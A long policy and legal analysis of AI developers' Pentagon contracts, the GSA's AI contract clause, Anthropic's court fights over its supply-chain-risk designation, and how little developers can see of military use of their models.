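OpenAI said that even if the government relaxed its laws or policies, the Pentagon would still have to meet the old standards, because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". When an X user asked where this was in the contract, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

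Howard and Versweyveld argued that a court would instead read "lawful" as lawful at the time someone acts, unless the contract says otherwise. They cited a 1911 Supreme Court case about a couple who had received free railway passes for life as compensation for injuries. After Congress banned free passes, the court let the railway stop honouring them. They also cited a 1996 case about savings banks whose contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes". They said the court took that phrase to include statutes that Congress had not yet passed.

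In both cases, Congress had passed a new law that took away something people had been promised, and the court would not let an old contract block it. OpenAI's critics have a different concern, that the government will relax its rules and the contract's limits will loosen with them. Neither case rules out a Pentagon promise to follow a stricter standard than the law requires. The Pentagon made such a promise in 2025, when it accepted Anthropic's restrictions.

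Howard and Versweyveld have a better argument, based on the wording. A "freezing clause" is an express term that the law on the date of signing will govern a contract, and the text OpenAI published has no such clause. They accept that OpenAI might have left one out of its excerpts, but think it would be odd to withhold the words that best supported its case. OpenAI did cite the Pentagon's weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which gives its reading some support, but that sentence is about testing weapons before deployment. If a court held the Pentagon to the 2023 version, it would have to keep testing autonomous weapons but could still use them. The surveillance statutes appear with years only because the years are part of their names.

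Even if OpenAI is right, freezing the law would also preserve what the law now permits. That includes buying Americans' data.

### Hosting, filters and engineers

OpenAI described other safeguards besides the wording. It said that it would supply the models only through the cloud, run its own filters and keep "full discretion" over them, and have engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. It also said that it would not supply models without safety training and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

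OpenAI argued that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is true of some weapons, such as a drone that must keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio. But while a drone is connected, a model on a server could choose targets and send them to it without a person approving each one. Cloud hosting doesn't hinder surveillance, since large databases are usually kept on servers.

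OpenAI's control over its filters could matter more, because a company with full discretion over a filter could block a request that the law allows. The Pentagon had objected to giving Anthropic a veto, even though Anthropic had only contract terms and no technical means of enforcing them. So either the Pentagon gave OpenAI a stronger power than the one it had refused Anthropic, or some other part of the contract restricts how OpenAI may use that power. The clauses that OpenAI published don't concern filters, so they don't settle which.

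The amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all the text under that heading. The section could give OpenAI the right to check how the Pentagon uses its models, or it could equally describe how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI's software.

The government redacted less of the passage on engineers. OpenAI staff will help government employees install and use the system, and may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. OpenAI had presented these engineers as a safeguard, but the document describes their job as making the product work for the customer. They can do both, but an engineer assigned to help a headquarters during a war would find it hard to object to what the headquarters is doing.

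In March, The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language, and a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier public statements. In September another spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that all three limits were "also reflected in our signed agreement". Each limit loosely matches some wording in the published clauses. But Evans stated the limits without exceptions, while the February clauses on weapons and automated decisions apply only where another rule requires a human.

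### xAI and Google

Outsiders know least about xAI's agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, like OpenAI, had agreed to allow use for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. None of xAI's wording for classified work is public, and the company did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract. xAI may have asked for no limits or may have some that nobody has disclosed.

Google's terms became public through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributed the account to an anonymous source inside Google and said that the full contract details are classified. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that the news broke hours after more than 560 Google employees published a signed letter urging Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal.

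The leaked terms of Google's deal with the Pentagon allow "any lawful government purpose". In a passage quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the two agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Unlike OpenAI's published clauses, the passage explicitly mentions choosing targets.

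In other ways Google's wording is weaker. Google used "should not", which reads more like advice. Lawyers normally write "shall not" or "will not" for a duty, as OpenAI did. Somebody must also decide how much human control is "appropriate", and Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. It is unclear whether the words about human oversight apply only to weapons. If they also apply to surveillance, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance of Americans as long as a suitable official supervised it.

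Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, so the Pentagon could ask it to loosen a filter that got in the way. This is the sharpest difference from OpenAI's account of its own deal, which gives OpenAI full discretion and so would let it tighten a filter after learning of a misuse. The leaked phrases do not show whether Google may ever refuse a request.

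Google did turn down some military work that year. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. A company can still decline to build a particular weapon after agreeing to any lawful use of its general models. But the Pentagon could use Google's models for some of the same work without asking Google to join a project.

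### The eight companies of 1 May

The Pentagon announced its classified agreements together on 1 May. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, listed seven companies that day, and Oracle brought the total to eight. The Pentagon said it would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the standards for classified cloud systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

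| Company | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excerpts from the February contract, the surveillance language added in March, and a heavily redacted contract document | The rest of the contract, including "System Oversight", and whether the terms had changed by May |
| SpaceX, which now includes xAI | Its acceptance of any lawful use | All the wording, and whether it contains any limits |
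| Google | A few leaked phrases | The full contract |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Their names, the networks, and the phrase "lawful operational use" | All the wording, and any limits on surveillance or weapons |

The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. Those companies may still have such terms, because the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks and still had to give The Intercept the others.

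The companies also supply different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud services, where the Pentagon could use other companies' models. If Microsoft still applies its own policies to the OpenAI tools it sells to the Pentagon, OpenAI's limits might not cover every use of its models on these networks. Reflection makes open models but had not released one to the public when Warren wrote to Hegseth in July. If it delivers a model's weights to the Pentagon, it will have little technical control over the model afterwards.

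Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies terms that it had refused Anthropic. The second question matters because OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. If the Pentagon did, Anthropic turned down something close to the clauses above. If it didn't, the companies' different choices are weaker evidence of different principles.

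### Is "lawful" a limit?

OpenAI maintains that its agreement protects the same things as Anthropic's limits, and protects them better. Howard and Versweyveld collected reactions from several lawyers who disagreed as soon as they read the February clauses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the only real restriction besides obeying the law was obeying Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change whenever it likes. Rozenshtein, the law professor who had analysed the Defense Production Act, increasingly doubted that the terms restricted the department in substance. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called everything after "all lawful use" little more than "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

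These critics were right that a clause that only repeats the law adds no new prohibition, though naming particular laws may reassure people. The contract already limited the Pentagon to lawful purposes, so an illegal search would break it even if the Fourth Amendment were never mentioned. The Pentagon may have agreed to the clause for the same reason. The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had argued that existing law and policy already covered both of Anthropic's limits. If it believed this, it gave up nothing by signing a clause that repeated existing law.

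The law does not restrict some uses of location data. For example, a Pentagon office could buy a year of location records for every phone in San Diego, which has a large naval base. An analyst could then ask a model to list everyone who regularly enters the base and spends many evenings at casinos, because foreign spies look for people with gambling debts.

Amodei had already pointed out that the government can buy such records without a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse them in bulk could amount to mass surveillance "in effect", and that current law does not restrict this either. A contract that requires only a lawful purpose would therefore let the analyst do this.

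OpenAI's original February clause would probably not have stopped the analyst either. Catching foreign spies is a foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon could argue that records for sale to anyone are not "private information", and that a search of one city, with the results deleted after a month, is not "unconstrained". Each argument is open to challenge, but together they would give a government lawyer ample grounds to defend the search. *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026) carried a headline saying that the law "doesn't say what Sam Altman claims it does", which was a fair criticism with respect to bought data.

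The March amendment changes the answer, and OpenAI would have the better argument under it. The analyst is deliberately tracking Americans with commercial data, which is almost exactly what the new text describes. The Pentagon could argue that the text prohibits only illegal surveillance, because it begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". But buying the data is legal, so on that reading the words about purchased information would prohibit almost nothing, and judges usually avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect.

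On this point, the amended contract is stricter than the law, and the critics' description of the February text no longer fits it. The amendment is also stricter than Anthropic's limit in one respect. Anthropic wanted to prohibit *mass* domestic surveillance, but the new wording omits "mass" and so seems to cover the deliberate tracking of a single American.

The analyst could instead ask the model to find the phone of a foreign intelligence officer who visited San Diego in May, and every phone that spent time near it. The model would have to search everybody's records, and the results would include Americans who met the officer or happened to sit in the same café. The analyst would know this in advance but would be looking for a foreigner. It is unclear whether that counts as "deliberate" monitoring of Americans, and the published text does not define the word.

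Intelligence agencies call this kind of collection "incidental". Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow it. Anthropic's limit was also unclear about such mixed data, so on this point OpenAI did not give up a clear protection that Anthropic had insisted on.

The rules also depend on which office does the search. The National Security Agency would need a further agreement to use OpenAI's models for it. But a combatant command has its own intelligence staff, and OpenAI's assurance about "intelligence agencies" does not clearly cover them. If the same office used Google's model, the analyst would face only the leaked advice that the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance.

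No comparable amendment covers weapons. Under the published text, the Pentagon can still use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons whenever the law and Pentagon policy do not require human control. The safeguards OpenAI adds to the law on weapons are mainly its hosting, filters and staff. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger for weapons than for surveillance.

### The same term for civilian agencies

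OpenAI's clauses bind only the Pentagon. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which have far more reason than the Pentagon to watch people inside the United States, usually buy software under civilian rules. On 6 March 2026, a week after OpenAI's deal, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, published a draft clause that would have added the Pentagon's demand to those rules.

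GSA's draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of a company's "discretionary policies", and it would have prevailed over any conflicting company terms. The law firm Baker Botts warned contractors that this would override vendors' safety policies. Another firm, Burr & Forman, described the Anthropic dispute as background to the draft in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

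Hegseth's memo dealt with usage policies, while GSA's draft went further and also covered how the system responds to requests. But GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A company would presumably have had to switch off a filter that blocked, say, requests to profile protesters. If the model itself had been trained to decline those requests, the draft prohibited the refusals but did not require the company to change the model, which is the only reliable way to remove them.

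The draft also let an agency and a supplier agree to revise the licence for an individual order. A developer with something the agency badly wanted could therefore have negotiated a limit, but it would have had to do so for each order. A small company reselling a large developer's model would have had little chance of getting one.

Industry objected strongly, and in June GSA published a much narrower version (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Under the June wording, the government could use a model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract or order (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). For example, an agency that bought a model to translate documents could not start using it to track people just because tracking them was legal.

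Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with further changes that industry groups had requested. The changes that Will (2026) described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* do not include a return of the "any lawful" licence. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. GSA had asked for similar notice in its March draft, where it also told suppliers not to let their policies cause refusals. The two requests are compatible if the government wanted safeguards that it chose itself.

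The clause still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer that wants to keep a limit therefore has to check the work in each order before accepting it, because it may not be able to rely on its public usage policy later. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that applies without a formal rule, and plans to begin formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. GSA could restore the broader licence then, but for now civilian agencies have no general equivalent of Hegseth's demand.

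## May a government punish a developer for keeping its limits?

The Pentagon may stop buying from a developer whose limits it dislikes, and Anthropic never disputed that in court. Anthropic sued over whether the government could also label it a security risk and keep Claude out of other companies' military work. On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second security-risk designation, which Hegseth had made on the same day as the first but under a different law.

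### Two laws and two courts

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons, but only to reduce a "supply chain risk". The law defines this as the risk that an adversary will sabotage such a system, maliciously add an "unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on it or disrupt it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

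Hegseth also used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply chain risk is similar to the older law's, but it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and ends its list of threats with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The law normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a supplier is excluded, but Hegseth skipped that step by declaring the matter urgent.

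Under the 2018 law, challenges go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, and a supplier has 60 days from the notice to file one, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). The older law doesn't provide for direct appeal, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in an ordinary trial court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, along with Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit challenge on 9 March.

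### Judge Lin on retaliation

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred the government from enforcing the § 3252 designation and the two bans. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. In August, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. She rejected the company's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for some agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

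Anthropic's main claim was that the government had violated its First Amendment right to free speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same even without the speech.

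The government argued that nothing said during a contract dispute could count as protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been publicly discussing how far the government should go in using AI, which is a matter of public concern even when a contract prompts the discussion. The government did not contest that its actions would deter others. Lin relied mainly on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Hegseth's post condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in the memo justifying the designation that the company had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

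The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly about it. This is plausible, since Michael's memo also listed the refusal as a risk. But Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top secret clearance and recorded no concern about its supply chain. Hegseth first threatened a designation only after the disagreement became public.

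Another of Lin's reasons is less convincing. The government told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. But Hegseth's ultimatum in February had offered Anthropic that option. The government's statement is better evidence that its explanation in court did not match its behaviour at the time.

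### The four-page memo

The government's entire written case for the designation was Michael's four-page memo, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Pentagon regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was in charge of research and engineering, and he wrote the memo while negotiating with Anthropic. Neither the memo nor the letters to Congress discussed any less intrusive measure.

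The government's explanation then changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had denied having that access, he wrote only about the risk that a new version might contain something harmful. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only difference.

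Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security. But she read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks, and she found no reason to expect secret sabotage from a company that had stated its limits openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

She also thought the government had not acted as if it feared a saboteur. Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and since April officials had been discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cyber defence. The negotiations alone are weak evidence, because a government worried about a supplier's terms might want a deal that removed the worry. But few governments would seek cyber defence help from a company they expected to hide backdoors in its software.

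### What the Pentagon remained free to do

Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon can end its contracts with Anthropic, move to another developer and require any developer it hires to allow "any lawful use". Lin had already said in her March injunction that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, as long as it followed the usual laws.

Those laws include the First Amendment, so the government's freedom to stop buying has a limit. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin thought earlier cases had settled that it could not. In her view, the Pentagon may drop a supplier because its terms are inconvenient, but not because officials disliked an interview its chief executive gave. These motives may be hard to tell apart in practice, especially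 if officials reveal less in their posts than Hegseth did.

The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case, because the government conceded that no law authorised it. Hegseth had no power, for example, to stop a shipbuilder from using Claude to answer questions from its commercial customers. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, lists other concessions the Justice Department made before the March injunction. One was that a contractor could use Claude under a general licence even to write software for a national security system without breaching the § 3252 designation.

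### The appeals court upholds the other designation

Anthropic had less success in Washington. On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case, but they agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, called the designation "plain old bullying" and argued that the order did not endorse it.

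At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon would have had trouble planning around Claude if Anthropic had repeatedly added limits, but Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions during the talks. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that if a model did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

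On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented.

Katsas's reading of the 2018 law depends on taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, quotes both definitions. On this reading, a company is a supply chain risk if it might control its product in a way that withholds something the product could do. Katsas was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

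Anthropic had argued that it could not interfere with a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny. He was right that the Pentagon would keep needing new models, but the Pentagon also tests each one and decides when to install it, which is why Lin did not consider the danger urgent. Every other developer also trains its models, so the argument does not explain why Anthropic's were a special risk.

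Katsas then rejected the claim of retaliation. He agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but he found that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". He did not think Anthropic's support for more regulation of AI had caused the exclusion. If he is right, the government was responding to a business decision, as any customer might, rather than punishing an opinion. Few customers, however, can also stop their other suppliers from using the product.

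### Henderson's dissent

Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026) that Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. In her dissent, she noted that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it too requires an intentional, deceptive attempt at subversion. A supplier that writes its restrictions into a contract deceives nobody, and she did not believe Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

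The list also gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item, which suggests that it knew how to require a bad motive when it wanted to. Another item, "extract data", does not obviously require malice either. Henderson also drew on the history of the law. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) agreed with her on this, arguing that the majority had relied on a dictionary while Congress's statements pointed to a narrower set of threats.

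Henderson's reading also fits this dispute better in one respect. The two limits were only contract terms and would not have stopped Claude from working for an officer who ignored them, so it is hard to call them a manipulation of the product. Henderson objected that the majority's reading makes manipulation a "certainty", and not just a risk, as soon as a supplier is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

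She also worried about whichever company replaced Anthropic. It would face the same choice, she wrote: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### Where the rulings conflict

Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, dismissed Hegseth's announcement on 2 March as "political theater". They were half right, since only one of the two designations survived in court. The two courts disagreed on fewer points than the different outcomes suggest.

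| Question | Lin, on § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on § 4713 | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law is about covert sabotage by an adversary | Yes, because it could control Claude so as to withhold a function | No, the definitions differ |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term | Yes |
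| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon deal properly with less intrusive measures? | No, it discussed none | Yes, it could choose a clean break | Largely, though under different laws |
| Can the Pentagon stop buying Claude? | Yes, for a lawful reason | Yes | No |

On the definitions, Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The government had also argued on 3 September that the designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). The distinction is fair because a company can control its product in a way the Pentagon dislikes without being an adversary who subverts it.

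The courts did contradict each other about the government's motive, a question that does not depend on either definition. They considered the same quarrel and relied heavily on the same memo. One reason they disagreed is that they were judging different actions. Lin considered Trump's order and Hegseth's post as well as a designation, and a clause in a military contract can't easily explain a ban at the federal housing finance agency. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Lin also found evidence of retaliation in the memo itself.

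The judges also focused on different speech. Katsas contrasted the term Anthropic refused with its support for regulation, while Lin focused more on how Anthropic had talked about its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth could have been indifferent to Anthropic's views on regulation, as Katsas believed, and still have been furious about its interviews.

The evidence supports both motives. Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" from every supplier before the quarrel became public, so he plainly wanted the term for its own sake. But Anthropic's refusal better explains why the Pentagon would drop the company than why it would add the label and the insults. Katsas partly explained the label by noting that Claude would have remained in contractors' products if the Pentagon had only stopped its own purchases. He thought Hegseth could avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by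 each major contractor. Lin responded to a similar argument by saying that the memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules can already keep a supplier out of many subcontracts.

The disagreement over notice is awkward for the D.C. Circuit because of a ruling it had made in August. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company", and the court held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond first. It would not presume that an earlier response would have made no difference. In Anthropic's case, the majority decided that any mistake was harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and refused on 3 June to change its decision. That distinguishes the two cases, but a reply to officials who are already defending their decision in court is probably worth less than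 one they read before making it.

While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies such as the State Department may use Claude, and military contractors can use it for unrelated business. It is less clear whether a contractor may use Claude as an everyday tool for writing military software. The Justice Department conceded that contractors may do so under § 3252, but the concession did not cover § 4713.

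### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also objected to the lack of notice and said the decision conflicted with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit cases and with Lin's ruling. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

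The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse found three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and appeals courts reject most such requests. But the split vote and the disagreement with Lin make this request stronger than most. If the full court declines, Anthropic can still go to the Supreme Court.

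### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

Supporters of the September ruling see it as a matter of who is responsible for the troops. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, took the ruling's central point to be that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Katsas made the related argument that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The argument is serious, because if a restriction stopped a system from working in a battle, Hegseth would have to answer for the deaths, and a judge or a software company would not. It supports refusing to buy Claude, or telling contractors not to build it into weapons, but does not by itself justify doing so without notice or under a law that also covers saboteurs.

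Anthropic had far more outside support in the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs on its side from former military secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, and OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity. The court accepted only one brief supporting the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The number of briefs doesn't show which side was right on the law, and many of Anthropic's supporters feared for their own interests. But the employees of its two competitors thought the designation dangerous even though their companies stood to gain from it.

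CCIA, which had also supported Anthropic in court, argued that the ruling turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing American companies. Software licences commonly restrict how the software is used. A company might, for example, sell the Pentagon a program for analysing medical scans and forbid its use on prisoners during interrogations. On the majority's reading, this restriction could make the company a supply chain risk, even though the company had stated it before the sale and the Pentagon had agreed to it.

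The Pentagon would still have to decide that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. These requirements should protect most suppliers, because officials have little reason to exclude a useful product over a restriction that never interferes with their work. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a complete break without requiring him to study the alternatives in detail, so a supplier could not count on a court to enforce the requirements strictly. Some companies may drop their restrictions in response, and others may avoid military work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer products to choose from.

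The ruling also affects the developers that accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters around its models on classified networks. If it used a filter to block a lawful request, it would be controlling its product to withhold a function, which is how Katsas read "manipulate" and "deny". A technical safeguard could therefore expose a developer to the 2018 law more clearly than Anthropic's contract terms did. Google faces less risk because it agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks.

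Developers have firmer protection for their speech than for refusing the government's terms. Neither ruling would allow the government to exclude a company for publicly criticising Pentagon terms it had accepted. A company that quietly refused the same terms could not be designated under § 3252, at least on Lin's reading, but the Pentagon could still exclude it under the 2018 law.

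## Can a developer find out whether its limits are respected?

Anthropic fought the Pentagon over two limits, though it had no way to check whether the Pentagon respected them. How much a developer can learn about how a customer uses its model depends mostly on who runs the computers. A developer can read a great deal when the model runs on its own servers, but it may not even know whether anyone is still using the model on a classified network.

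### What the developer can see

| Where the model runs | What someone could log | Who could read the log | What the developer could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Every prompt and answer | The developer | A single answer, or the customer's whole account |
| A cloud partner's servers | Every prompt and answer | The cloud company or the customer, and the developer if the contract allows it | Whatever its own filters catch, if it runs any there |
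| A contractor's product | Prompts, answers and what the user then did in the product | The contractor and the customer | Usually nothing directly, though it can complain to the contractor |
| A classified network | Any of the above | People with the right clearance | For Claude, nothing after installation |

A single deployment can fall under several of these headings. The military got Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, on a classified network.

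Developers supervise ordinary commercial customers most closely. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. But Anthropic still sees only what passes through the model. If a customer asked Claude to rank twenty buildings by military importance, Anthropic could read the request but would not learn whether an officer checked the list before anyone fired.

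When a developer supplies its model through a cloud partner, its ability to detect violations depends largely on who operates the filters. OpenAI says that under its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon it runs and updates the filters itself, and that this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

A contractor may see more of how a model is used than its developer can. Palantir was the Pentagon's main channel for Claude, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, said of large language models, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (Mathews, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, 2026). Palantir's software could record both Claude's answer and what the user does with it. Claude itself may handle only a small part of the job, since language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customised Palantir application (Albergotti, *Palantir partnership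 is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, 2026). It might be asked to summarise six reports, for example, with no sign that the summary will end up in a target file.

Karp also said that the Pentagon was not using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and, as far as he knew, had no plans to. He was better placed to know than Amodei, but he sells to the Pentagon and believes it should have "wide license" to use these products, so his statement is not an independent check. Anthropic could ask Palantir questions at their regular meetings. But one such conversation, about Venezuela, had helped start Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, so the company had reason to be careful about asking again.

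Anthropic could see almost nothing of how Claude was used on classified networks. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit, the company said that it could not operate or read any monitoring system once Claude was in use on a partner's platform, and that it could influence the model only before then. Claude Gov includes a tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the tool cannot block anything. It is unclear who in the government, if anyone, reads the scores.

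Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could do, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the government did not dispute these facts, and they also meant that Anthropic could not tell whether anyone had broken its rules.

### The raid in Venezuela

Most of what is known about Claude's part in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 comes from anonymous sources. Two of them told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, but its *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) notes that the military had previously used the model to analyse satellite images and intelligence. The Wall Street Journal could not establish Claude's exact role either, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*.

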